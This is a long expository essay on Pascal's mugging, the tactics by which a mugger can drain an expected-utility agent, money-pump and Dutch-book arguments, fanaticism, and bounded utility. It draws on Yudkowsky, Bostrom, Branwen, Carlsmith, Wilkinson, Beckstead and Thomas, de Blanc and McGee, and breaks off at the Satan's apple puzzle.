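# Repeated small-payment exploits against expected-utility agents, and what limits the total loss

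## How a series of small requests works on an expected-utility agent

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory. A stranger asks for something small, such as five dollars or a wallet, and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it outweighs the price. An agent that maximises expected utility pays. If the stranger repeats the offer, the agent pays again because the calculation has not changed. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should bet on God because the prize is infinite. The mugger promises only finite rewards, so objections to the wager that depend on the odd properties of infinity do not apply.

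### Expected utility and the acceptance rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes three components of expected utility theory. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A probability function gives each event a number between 0 and 1, the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that the event will happen. The third component is a rule that multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an act by the agent's credence in that outcome, adds up the products, and selects the act with the highest total.

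In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the essayist Gwern Branwen imagines an ordinary bet on a fair coin that pays $6 on heads and costs $4 on tails. Under the rule, the bet is worth half of $6 minus half of $4, or $1. Refusing is worth $0, so the agent accepts. This works well for the agent because, over many flips, its average winnings settle near $1 a flip.

Dollars only stand in for utility here. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that each extra unit of money is worth less to a person who already has plenty. The encyclopedia's companion entry on expected utility retells his example, in which a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance at 20,000, but a pauper cannot. This effect would soon weaken the offer of a mugger who promised only money, which is one reason the muggers in the literature promise lives or happy days.

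An agent also needs starting credences. Its prior for a claim is its credence in that claim before it receives a given piece of evidence. When it receives the evidence, it adopts the credence it previously had in the claim on the supposition that the evidence was true. Philosophers call this conditionalizing.

For a single request the calculation is short. The agent hands over a price c for certain, and with credence p it receives the promised reward R. Paying has an expected utility of pR − c and refusing has an expected utility of 0, so the agent pays whenever

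p × R > c.

The agent pays when pR > c, or equivalently when R > c/p, where c is the price, R is the promised reward, and p is the agent's credence that the mugger will deliver it. For any price and any credence above zero, some reward is therefore large enough to make the agent pay, and the mugger only has to name it. He is certain to succeed if utility has no upper bound, so that a large enough R exists, and if p does not fall too quickly as R rises.

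### Yudkowsky's threat

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In his example, a mugger demands five dollars. He says our world is a computer simulation, and that unless he is paid, he will use magic powers from outside it to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people.

The number uses Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation, in which each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows stack exponents, so 3^^3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the stacking, so 3^^^3 is a tower of threes more than seven trillion levels high. With four arrows, the number of repetitions is itself 3^^^3. Even 3^^^3 has more digits than the observable universe has atoms.

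The mugger's number can be written in six characters, and a program that computes it, given unlimited time and memory, is hardly longer. Some theorists propose setting priors by Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. It gives a hypothesis a prior probability of roughly 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the hypothesis (its Kolmogorov complexity). Each extra bit halves the prior, but the program's running time and memory use don't affect it. Adding one more arrow to the mugger's number therefore lowers the prior by a modest factor, while the number of lives at stake grows by a vastly larger one.

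Branwen mentions a smaller example, a 475-byte C program by Fabrice Bellard. It computes the prime 2^6,972,593 − 1, which has more than two million digits. If a prior halves the credence for each of the program's 3,800 bits, the resulting credence is about 1 in 10^1,144. Multiplying that credence by a reward of 2^6,972,593 − 1 units still gives an expected reward with more than two million digits.

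There are far fewer short programs than two-million-digit numbers, so a typical number of that size needs a program about as long as the number itself and has a correspondingly tiny prior. But the mugger can pick one of the exceptions that a short program can produce.

Yudkowsky grants that the story of magic powers is complicated and that its prior is lower than the plain English wording would suggest. But that penalty is fixed. It stays the same however many arrows the mugger adds, and even a probability with as many zeros as the Bible has letters makes no visible dent in 3^^^^3. His own worry was about a machine programmed to reason this way, which would have no instinct to laugh the mugger off, and he wrote that he had no satisfactory answer. (Under priors of this type the expected utility of an act may not even converge to a number, a difficulty that belongs with the case for bounded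 utility.)

One commenter under the post asked why paying should make the deaths less likely at all, since a being with strange powers might just as well kill people because the agent paid. The objection is fair, and it shows that p in the acceptance rule is the credence that the good outcome follows if the agent pays, minus the credence that it follows if the agent refuses. Another reader replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. That is a weak reason, but it is enough here because, unless the two credences cancel almost exactly, 3^^^^3 lives multiplied by the gap between them will far outweigh five dollars. In Pascal's wager, by contrast, Yudkowsky notes that one can set a rival god with the opposite demands against every god, and since all the stakes are infinite, it is easy to argue that they cancel.

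### Bostrom's offer

*Pascal's mugging*, a dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), replaces the threat with an offer. The mugger, who has forgotten his gun, asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back double its value the next day. Pascal declines, and declines again when the mugger raises the offer to ten times its value. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers him 2,000 times the wallet's contents.

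Pascal has a good reason to refuse to hand over his wallet, which holds 10 livres: the more the mugger promises, the less likely Pascal thinks he is to be paid. He might give a 1 in 1,000 chance to seeing 100 livres tomorrow, but a much lower chance to seeing 20,000.

The mugger then claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite amount of utility. He asks Pascal how likely it is that he has this power and will use it to keep any promise he might make, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, or 1 util, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected reward is now 100 utils, and he would lose only 1 by giving up the wallet, so he hands it over.

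By then Pascal has accepted that his utility is unbounded, that 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, and that he neither avoids risk nor discounts the future. He loses his wallet because he also states a single credence to cover every possible promise before he hears which one the mugger will make. He can then no longer argue, as he did earlier, that a bigger promise deserves less belief.

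The offer is also harder to dismiss than the threat. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an agent can commit in advance to ignoring blackmail and still be open to trades that look good for both sides.

### The same deal again

In Bostrom's story, Pascal loses one wallet, but Branwen considers a mugger who keeps asking. In his version, the mugger promises 100 quadrillion units in exchange for 20, and the agent thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep the promise. The expected reward is 100, so the agent calculates a net gain of 80 and pays. The mugger can repeat the offer until the agent is "flat-broke".

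Suppose the agent starts with 1,000 units, enough for fifty payments. It calculates that making all fifty would bring a net expected gain of 4,000 units. But the chance that even one of the fifty promises is kept is at most 50 in a quadrillion, or one in 20 trillion, and if none is kept, the agent ends with nothing.

After fifty coin flips at +6 and −4, the agent has about a 6 per cent chance of being behind, and that chance keeps shrinking with more flips. Repetition therefore makes the coin flip a safe source of income. In the mugging, repetition would start to help only after roughly a quadrillion payments, and the agent runs out of money after fifty.

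The agent learns only slowly from its losses if the mugger is careful. Because he promises delivery the next day, he can make all fifty requests in one evening, before any promise has failed. If he returns a day later and the agent has cut its credence to an eighth of what it was, the old promise is worth 12.5 in expectation and the agent refuses. However, it will accept any promise above 160 quadrillion. A new mugger can also start with no record of broken promises.

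In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, a friend warns Pascal that a whole gang is mugging people this way. They ask each victim for his credence, then promise a reward large enough to make paying worthwhile in expectation. At this rate, the friend says, Pascal will lose his wallet again tomorrow. Pascal calls that good news, since it means still more expected utility. His answer follows from the acceptance rule, because if the first payment was right, accepting an equally good offer tomorrow is right too.

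Growing poverty doesn't protect the agent either. Its last 20 units, which buy food, are worth more to it than its first 20, so it loses more utility with each payment. The mugger can make up for any finite loss with a larger promise. He can also ask for things other than money. Branwen's examples include becoming the mugger's disciple, spending a lifetime on statistical analysis of the Bible, and helping to bomb buildings. Branwen takes all this as a sign that something has gone wrong with the agent and says it looks like a money pump or a Dutch book, though whether either label fits is open to dispute.

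### Repeating, escalating, splitting

The mugger has three separate tactics, and a defence against one of them may do nothing against another.

In repeating, the mugger makes an accepted request again on the same terms, asking for 20 units for a promise of 100 quadrillion, then 20 more for the same promise. In escalating, the mugger raises the promised reward until the agent accepts. An agent with a credence of one in a quadrillion refuses to pay 20 for a promise of 10 quadrillion, because the expected reward is only 10, so the mugger raises the promise to 100 quadrillion. In splitting, the mugger breaks a refused request into many smaller ones with the same total price and reward. Branwen's mugger, for example, asks for a penny 2,000 times instead of $20 at once.

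Splitting a large request into a series of small ones works by making each promise easier to believe. If the agent gave every promise the same credence, splitting would be pointless, because each small request would be exactly as good a bargain as the large one. How well splitting works, and how far the requests can escalate, depends on how quickly the agent's credence falls as the promised reward rises.

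### Slow, proportional and fast decay

In a simple model, the agent's credence that the mugger will keep his promise varies as 1/R^a, where R is the promised reward, assumed to be large, and a is a fixed number measuring how suspicious bigger promises make the agent. The expected reward of a single request then varies as R^(1−a). Decay is slow if a is below 1 (credence falls more slowly than the promise grows), proportional if a equals 1, and fast if a is above 1. The figures below show the effect of raising the promise from 10,000 units to 1,000,000, with credence set at exactly 1/R^a.

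| Decay | Credence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (a = 1/2) | from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | from 100 to 1,000 |
| Proportional (a = 1) | from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | stays at 1 |
| Fast (a = 2) | from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a trillion | from 0.0001 to 0.000001 |

Under slow decay, the expected reward has no upper limit, so escalation always succeeds eventually. With a = 1/2 and a price of 20, any promise above 400 is enough.

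Someone can exploit the same agent by splitting a large request into smaller ones. Suppose the agent is offered 256 units for a price of 20. Its credence that it will receive them is 1 in 16, so it expects 16 units and refuses. If it is offered 64 units for a price of 5, its credence is 1 in 8, so it expects 8 units and accepts. By accepting four of these smaller offers, it pays 20 for a promised 256 units, the same total terms it refused as a single offer.

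Bostrom's Pascal moves between these cases in one conversation. Before giving in, he thinks a payout of 20,000 livres is much less likely than one of 100, but he doesn't give a probability for the larger payout. It is 200 times larger, so 1 in 200,000 would have been proportional decay, and anything lower would have been fast decay. When he finally gives in, he has no decay (a = 0), the extreme of the slow case. A simplicity prior fits no single value of a, because its probabilities for compressible numbers are so different from those for other numbers. For the numbers a mugger would choose, though, its decay is slower than any a above zero would give.

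Branwen argues for proportional decay. Whichever kind of decay an agent has, its acceptance rule compares one price with one reward and doesn't count what the agent has already paid. In his example, the series stops only when the agent runs out of money. This leaves open what, if anything, limits the agent's total exposure, which is the most a mugger can get from it over a whole series of requests.

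## The case for continuing to pay

Branwen's agent ends up broke, but that alone doesn't prove it chose badly. A family that insures its house for forty years and never has a fire also pays every time and gets nothing back. A defender of the agent can accept its credences and utilities as they stand and ask which payment was the mistake.

### Expectations add

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. This holds for any finite set of bets, even bets that depend on one another. Suppose request number i has a price cᵢ and a promised reward Rᵢ, and the agent's credence in the promise is pᵢ. A series of n requests then has an expected net gain of

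(p₁R₁ − c₁) + (p₂R₂ − c₂) + … + (pₙRₙ − cₙ).

The agent pays only when the bracket for that request is positive, and a finite sum of positive numbers is positive. (With infinitely many bets this can fail, a point that matters for the case for putting a ceiling on utility.)

On Branwen's terms, the agent pays 20 units for a promise of 100 quadrillion, which it believes has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being kept. An agent with 100,000 units can afford 5,000 such payments. Each has an expected net gain of 80 units, so the whole series has an expected net gain of 400,000. The chance that the mugger ever keeps a promise is about 5 in a trillion.

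That last figure assumes that the promises are independent. More plausibly, the mugger would keep all of them or none, because he either has his powers or he doesn't. In that case the chance of any reward drops to one in a quadrillion, but the reward would be 5,000 times as large, so the expected gain is still 400,000.

By the agent's own figures, stopping early forgoes most of the expected gain. If it stops after 2,000 payments, it still has 60,000 units, but its expected gain is 160,000 instead of 400,000. Each request it declines reduces that gain by another 80. All 5,000 payments have the same terms, so a critic who thinks that 5,000 are too many has to say which one was the first mistake.

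### Whether the agent is a money pump

Branwen thought the series looked like a money pump or a Dutch book. If he were right, the defence would fail, because philosophers treat both as signs of irrationality. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) explains that such an argument has to show that an otherwise rational agent would end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face.

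His opening example is a professor with three possible contracts. The professor prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000 because it pays a lot more. The professor also prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean takes a $20 bribe for each swap to a preferred contract. After three swaps, the professor holds the original contract and is $60 poorer.

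A professor who foresaw the swaps could refuse one, so Gustafsson rearranges the offers. With the same contracts, the dean begins by asking for $20 to leave the full professorship alone. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if the professor refuses that too, the assistant post. Working backwards, the professor sees that at the last offer they would choose the assistant post over the full professorship. The middle offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and they would choose associate. That makes the first offer a choice between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20. Because the professor's preferences are cyclic, they prefer the full professorship minus $20, and so they pay even though they foresee every offer.

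The mugged agent, too, will plan to accept all 5,000 requests if it is told about them beforehand. But it never returns to its starting position. It begins with 100,000 units and ends with 5,000 promises, which it values at 500,000 units in expectation and could not have obtained without paying.

Gustafsson also requires that the exploiter not rely on knowledge the agent lacks, since losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality. For example, losing money to a card sharp doesn't show that a person's preferences are incoherent. A mugger who knows he is lying also has knowledge that the agent lacks.

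In *Money pumping* (2009), Stuart Armstrong distinguishes strong money pumps from weak ones. A strong money pump returns both parties to the same assets and lotteries they started with before any lottery is drawn, so the exploiter can repeat it until the victim's cash is gone. A weak money pump allows lotteries to be drawn along the way and leaves the victim where it would have been without trading, minus the fees. Repeated mugging resembles a strong money pump in that the mugger keeps coming back, but it doesn't qualify because each payment adds another promise to what the agent holds.

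The mugging isn't a weak pump either. Armstrong shows that no one can weakly pump an agent with certainty if its preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. The relevant axiom is independence, which says that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, it also likes a gamble between A and some third thing at least as much as the same gamble with B in place of A. Suppose such an agent trades one lottery for another that it prefers, and a draw then settles part of the outcome. Independence implies that the new lottery must be strictly better than the old one after at least one possible result of the draw. In the mugging, that result is the mugger keeping a promise, and a single kept promise puts the agent ahead by 100 quadrillion units, less the 100,000 it spent.

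A Dutch book also needs a loss in every possible case. Someone who is 60 per cent confident that it will rain and 60 per cent confident that it won't will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. They spend $1.20 and collect $1 whatever the weather, because their credences add up to more than 100 per cent. The mugged agent's credences add up correctly, and its 5,000 payments can't lose in every possible case, because their expected total would then be negative.

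Gustafsson's weaker principle, Limit Unexploitability, is closer to the mugging case. It rules out paying a fixed amount to an exploiter who runs only an arbitrarily small risk of having to give anything in return. He grants that this may be less plausible than the ban on sure losses, but he still finds it compelling. If the promised reward stays at 100 quadrillion, the mugged agent satisfies the principle, because it stops paying 20 units once its credence falls below 1 in 5 quadrillion. But a mugger who can raise the reward whenever the credence drops can get 20 units however low the credence falls. Gustafsson's own example keeps the prizes fixed, so his principle has to be extended to rule out the agent's behavior, though the extension is a natural one.

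Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025) describes a related case that is a real money pump. It uses the St Petersburg game, in which someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and the player receives 2^n units of value, where n is the number of flips. The expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, which is infinite. Suppose an agent with unbounded utility holds a ticket for a slightly better game, which pays one unit more in every case. Whatever finite prize that game yields, the agent would pay $100 to swap it for a fresh ticket to the ordinary game. Because it foresees this, it pays $50 beforehand to make the swap impossible, though it could have kept its ticket for free by declining both offers. The pump requires a lottery with infinitely many possible prizes, and 5,000 requests for fixed rewards contain no such lottery. Kosonen says it is open to debate whether conclusions from infinite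 cases carry over to finite ones.

Branwen's labels don't fit, but his unease is still partly justified. The agent has at least a 99.9999999995 per cent chance of losing everything. Unlike a casino, which must have the money to cover a jackpot, the mugger needs no money or magic, only a story to which the agent can't assign zero credence and some idea of how the agent makes decisions.

### Choices that predictably lose

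The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends taking gambles that one fully expects to lose. In *On expected utility, part 2*, he says he would choose a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives over saving one life for certain, and he gives three arguments for this choice.

One argument for continuing to pay builds small chances out of large ones. Most people would give up saving one life for certain in return for a coin flip that saves five on heads. If the coin came up heads, many would then give up the certain five for another flip that saves fifteen on heads. Someone who makes both choices has accepted a 1 in 4 chance of saving fifteen in place of one certain life. Suppose a person is always indifferent between saving some number of lives for certain and a coin flip for twice as many. After seven flips, this person is indifferent between one certain life and a 0.8 per cent chance of saving 128.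 They should therefore prefer a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 to one certain life, since it offers a higher chance of saving more people.

Carlsmith's series of double-or-nothing coin flips reaches about the mugger's odds after fifty flips. The chance of winning all fifty is 1 in 1.13 quadrillion, and 20 units doubled fifty times comes to about 22.5 quadrillion. The mugger offers more than four times that prize at slightly better odds. Anyone who would refuse him at a credence of one in a quadrillion therefore has to refuse one of the fifty flips.

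Carlsmith's next argument uses an urn with 100 numbered balls. The gamble saves 1,000 people if ball 1 is drawn. Bob, one of the 1,000, has no reason to prefer being saved by ball 1 rather than ball 2, because the two are equally likely. So Carlsmith moves Bob to ball 2, and keeps moving people until every ball saves ten. The gamble now saves ten people for certain. With a quadrillion balls, the same reassignment turns the mugger's 100 quadrillion units into 100 units on every ball, for a price of 20.

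In the last argument, 1,000 people are drowning. If the rescuer saves one of them at random, each has a 0.1 per cent chance of living. If the rescuer gambles, each has a 1 per cent chance, so every one of them wants the gamble. The mugger can make the same appeal if 100 quadrillion people are in danger and the agent's 20 units would otherwise save 20 of them, chosen at random. Each person has a 1 in 5 quadrillion chance of living if the agent saves the 20, and a 1 in a quadrillion chance if the agent pays a mugger who has promised to save everyone.

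Carlsmith doesn't take the arguments this far. He sets muggings aside because, unlike a draw from an enormous urn, they involve an adversary and a probability that seems made up. He also notes that the coin argument, combined with unbounded utility, leads to accepting any odds for a large enough prize. He calls this a red flag, and it is one reason he is interested in bounded utility functions. His remark about made-up probabilities is fair, but it is an objection to the agent's credence, not to its decision to pay. If the agent does give the promise one chance in a quadrillion, then under expected utility theory that credence counts exactly as much as the same chance of drawing a particular ball from an urn.

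### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts the conclusion that worries Carlsmith. He defines fanaticism as the view that for any probability above zero and any finite value v, there is a larger finite value V such that V with that probability is better than v for certain. In his main example, a donor can give $2,000 to one of two charities. One would buy bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other would fund research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, with a minute chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value theory favours the research even if that chance is 1 in 10^100.

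Wilkinson admits this is counterintuitive, but he doesn't think intuitions about tiny probabilities deserve much trust. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another study, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

He argues for fanaticism without assuming expected value theory. Anyone who rejects fanaticism, he argues, must turn down attractive trade-offs, and must either rank lotteries with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide between them. Their rankings will also depend on distant events they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt, and they will often fail to rank two lotteries the way they know they would if they learned more.

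Kosonen presents a compact argument about distant events, and it is easy to follow with small numbers. Suppose someone on Earth can create one happy life for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of creating eleven. On a remote planet, beyond anyone's influence, there will be no happy lives if the gamble on Earth would pay off. Otherwise there will be between one and ten, with a 9 per cent chance of each number. Adding the two places together gives these totals:

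| Choice on Earth | Chance of 1 life in total | Chance of each total from 2 to 10 | Chance of 11 lives in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One life for certain | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% chance of eleven lives | 9% | 9% | 10% |

The gamble moves one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best and changes nothing else, so it is plainly better overall. If events on a remote planet shouldn't affect a choice on Earth, the gamble is also better when that planet is ignored. The same argument applies to smaller chances. At one in a quadrillion, it favours the gamble over one certain life once the prize is slightly more than a quadrillion lives.

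Kosonen also reports a reply from Russell, who wrote the sequel to Bostrom's dialogue. The argument relies on two principles. Stochastic dominance favours one option over another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Separability allows people to ignore what they can't affect. Russell shows that the two principles conflict once lotteries can have infinitely many outcomes.

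Suppose Earth and the planet each play the St Petersburg game on the same coin, so that together they get twice 2^n lives. A worse version of the game gives one life fewer in every case. In Russell's example, both places instead play the worse version, with a second coin determining which gets one life and which gets one less than twice 2^n. The total is the same as before, although each place is playing a worse game, so dominance and separability can't both hold without restriction. A defender of fanaticism can keep dominance and apply separability only where the distant events are independent of the choice. This avoids Russell's contradiction and, according to Kosonen, still leads to fanaticism, though by a different example from the one in the table.

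### Paying in slivers of probability

Each time the victim pays the mugger, it adds another promise to those it already holds, so its chance of a reward rises very slightly. In two other well-known series, the agent exchanges its current prospect for a new one at each step, which slightly lowers its chance of getting anything.

Yudkowsky devised the Lifespan Dilemma in 2009, drawing on an argument by Wei Dai against unbounded utility functions. A person starts with an 80 per cent chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and a 20 per cent chance of dying within the hour. A powerful being called Omega offers, for one penny, to replace this gamble with a 79.99992 per cent chance of living for 10^(10^(10^10)) years. The chance of survival falls by one part in a million, while the new lifespan is 10 raised to the power of the old one. Even a person who cared only about the logarithm of their lifespan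 would see that logarithm rise from 10^10 to 10^(10^10).

Omega then keeps making the same kind of offer, free of charge. The person finds every trade attractive, but after about 2.3 billion of them, their chance of surviving the hour is 1 in 10^1000. In *Lifespan Dilemma*, steven0461 and Yudkowsky observe that it seems better to keep the original prospect, however long a lifespan the final one promises.

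Omega then offers to restore the original prospect for one more penny. A person who accepts has paid two cents to end up where they began, which this time is a genuine money pump. An agent whose utility is unbounded and rises steeply enough with lifespan would refuse and face almost certain death within the hour. Yudkowsky found the dilemma confusing and did not claim to have an answer.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) turns a similar story into a general result. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and cut the probability by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 swaps, she has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and she dies that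 night.

Suppose a large enough increase in a payoff can always outweigh a slight drop in its probability. Then a finite series of steps, each an improvement on the last, can lead from a certain payoff to a gamble with any positive probability of winning. If "better than" is transitive (A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C), then for any certain payoff and any tiny probability, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory with this result reckless. A theory can avoid recklessness only by being timid, which means holding that some slight drops in probability outweigh any increase in the payoff, or by giving up transitivity.

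Francis gives everyday examples of both extremes in a *Summary* of the paper. It would be timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper for fear of being hit by a car on the way to the shops. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because a lottery ticket might win tomorrow.

An agent that maximises expected value is reckless exactly when its value is unbounded, because only a ceiling on value can stop a bigger prize from making up for a smaller chance. An agent with no ceiling accepts all 50,000 of the devil's deals if it values every extra year equally. If each extra year is worth less to it than the one before, it may refuse some deals, but the devil can then persuade it by offering more years. A reckless agent also prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to every guaranteed finite one, as in Pascal's original wager. Beckstead and Thomas argue that recklessness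 is hard to avoid, because an agent that is unsure which theory of value is correct and weighs the theories by expected utility becomes reckless if it gives any credence to a reckless theory.

A timid agent refuses one of the deals, and at that point it is so cautious about a very good prospect that it would turn down any number of extra years to avoid a tiny additional risk. Its best option can also depend on what happened in remote parts of space and time. Timid theories still favour some long shots, so the agent isn't fully protected from those either.

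Giving up transitivity would let the dying woman approve of every deal and still prefer her first ticket to her last. But anyone who knew her preferences could then charge her for trading in a circle, as happens to Gustafsson's professor. Beckstead and Thomas say they are not inclined towards this option and largely leave it to other writers.

Rather than choose, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that people managed without formal decision theory for almost all of history and can set it aside when it leads to paradox, as it does with huge values. This lets the dying woman stop accepting deals, but it gives her no way to tell at which deal she should stop using the theory.

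The devil's customer knows the odds on every ticket, but the mugger's victim has to assign the odds itself. Beckstead and Thomas's argument does not require the victim to believe a large promise as readily as a small one. An agent can be reckless in their sense, accepting a gamble at any known odds if the prize is big enough, and still refuse a mugger who promises an enormous payoff, if its credence in his promises falls faster than the promised payoffs grow.

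## Putting a ceiling on utility

Suppose an agent values no outcome at more than 20 billion units of utility. If a mugger promises it 100 quadrillion units, the agent will value the promised outcome at 20 billion at most. With a credence of one in a quadrillion that the mugger will deliver, its expected reward is no more than 0.00002 units, so it won't give up 20 units in exchange.

Branwen considers this fix in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, though his version counts any reward above the ceiling as worth nothing. With a ceiling of 20 billion units, his agent would rather have 20 billion than 21 billion, and the mugger could get around the rule by promising exactly 20 billion. A standard bounded utility function never falls as outcomes improve and never exceeds some limit B. If B is 20 billion, the mugger can get 20 units only from an agent whose credence in him is above one in a billion. To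 resist threats like the one in Yudkowsky's example, the agent's utility function also needs a floor.

Stopping muggers would be a weak reason to change what an agent cares about, but two formal arguments are meant to show that unbounded utility causes problems even without a mugger.

### Expected utilities that don't converge

The mathematician Peter de Blanc gave the first argument. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, imagines an agent facing an unknown function that takes a whole number and returns a whole number. The agent has tried a finite set of inputs and wants to know the expected utility of a new one. He makes three assumptions:

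- The agent gives some positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
- Some computable rule takes a program's position in a list of all programs and returns a positive number that the program's probability never falls below. A prior that halves with each place in the list meets this condition.
- Utility is unbounded, and its size is always at least that of some unbounded function that a computer could calculate.

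The expected utility of the new input is a sum over hypotheses, in which each term is the hypothesis's probability multiplied by the utility of the output it predicts. De Blanc shows that this sum does not converge.

De Blanc's proof uses a function M that exceeds any computable function infinitely often. M(n) is the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for the new input, leaving out programs that never halt, and is related to the Busy Beaver numbers. For each program that sets a new record, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that reproduces all the known results and then returns an output whose utility is at least M(n) in absolute value. By the second assumption, this hypothesis has a probability of at least 1/q(n), where q is computable. Since M(n) exceeds q(n) infinitely often, infinitely many terms in the sum have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum cannot converge.

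If a utility function has both a ceiling and a floor, the expected-utility sum always converges. For computable utility functions, the converse also holds.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes. If the agent's utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If its utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined.

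An agent using the acceptance rule compares the mugger's promise with the price and assumes that everything else cancels out. In de Blanc's setting, the agent also has to count every other computable hypothesis about what might follow from paying or refusing, and neither option's total is a finite number. Such an agent has no grounds for paying the mugger, refusing him, or doing anything else.

De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the problem. He calls a bounded utility function possibly the simplest, but the agent could also consider fewer hypotheses, have a utility function that no program can compute, or care about something other than its own perceptions. The 2009 proof assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc calls this perhaps his most questionable assumption, because it is like caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family. The second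 assumption in the 2007 proof is also open to challenge. If a prior lowers a hypothesis's probability in proportion to the size of its payoff, no computable lower bound of the required kind exists, and the proof doesn't apply.

In a related argument, Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that the standard axioms of expected utility theory imply bounded utility. The relevant axiom is continuity, which requires that if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z, with a small enough chance of X, is worse than Y. Let X be a ticket for the St Petersburg game, Y a cup of tea and Z nothing. For an agent with unbounded utility, the ticket has infinite expected utility, and so does any chance of getting it, however small. No gamble on the ticket is worse than the tea, which violates continuity. A defender of unbounded utility has to weaken the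 axiom or exclude lotteries with infinitely many prizes.

### McGee's airtight Dutch book

Vann McGee gave the second formal argument in *An airtight Dutch book* (1999). He describes a series of bets that are each attractive to an agent with unbounded utility, but that together guarantee a loss. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) sets out a version in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The amounts below are in units of utility.

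| Bet | Loses | Wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if tails never comes | 3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 9 if it first comes on toss 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | 21 if it first comes on toss 3 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | 45 if it first comes on toss 4 | 0.0625 |

Each loss after the first is 2 more than twice the previous loss, and each win after the first is 3 more than twice the previous win. Every bet has a positive expected gain, so the agent takes them all. If tails first comes on toss 2, the agent wins 9 on the second bet and loses 10 on the third. If tails first comes on toss 3, it wins 21 and loses 22. The agent ends up down by 1 whenever tails first comes, and if tails never comes, it loses 1 on the first bet.

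An agent that stops after ten bets has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning 3,069 units, because it hasn't taken the eleventh bet, which would wipe out that win. It has a 99.8 per cent chance of losing 1 unit, and its expected gain is just under 2. Each extra bet makes the prize bigger and less likely, and an agent that takes infinitely many bets has no chance of a prize.

McGee concludes that rational agents must have bounded utility. If the agent's utility can rise at most 1,000 units above its present level, the series ends after the eighth bet, which wins 765, because the ninth would have to win 1,533. The agent then has eight good bets and a real chance of coming out ahead.

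Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, traces the problem to the way the bets add up. Each bet has an expected gain of 1, so the first n bets together are worth n, but the whole infinite series is worth −1. This mismatch can't occur if the running total of wins and losses always stays within some fixed limit. Lopez-Wild thinks such a limit is realistic because no real bookmaker has unlimited cash. His limit applies to the stakes, not to the agent's values. It would protect an agent from a mugger who promised money, but a mugger who claims magic powers is claiming that his stakes have no limit, so it would protect the agent only if the agent were certain that this claim was false.

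### Satan's apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne reject McGee's conclusion. In their view, the trouble comes from making infinitely many choices and can arise without gambling. In one of their puzzles, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell. After that day, God repeats the offer, adding two more days in Heaven to those already promised. The man accepts every time and spends eternity in Hell. His mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

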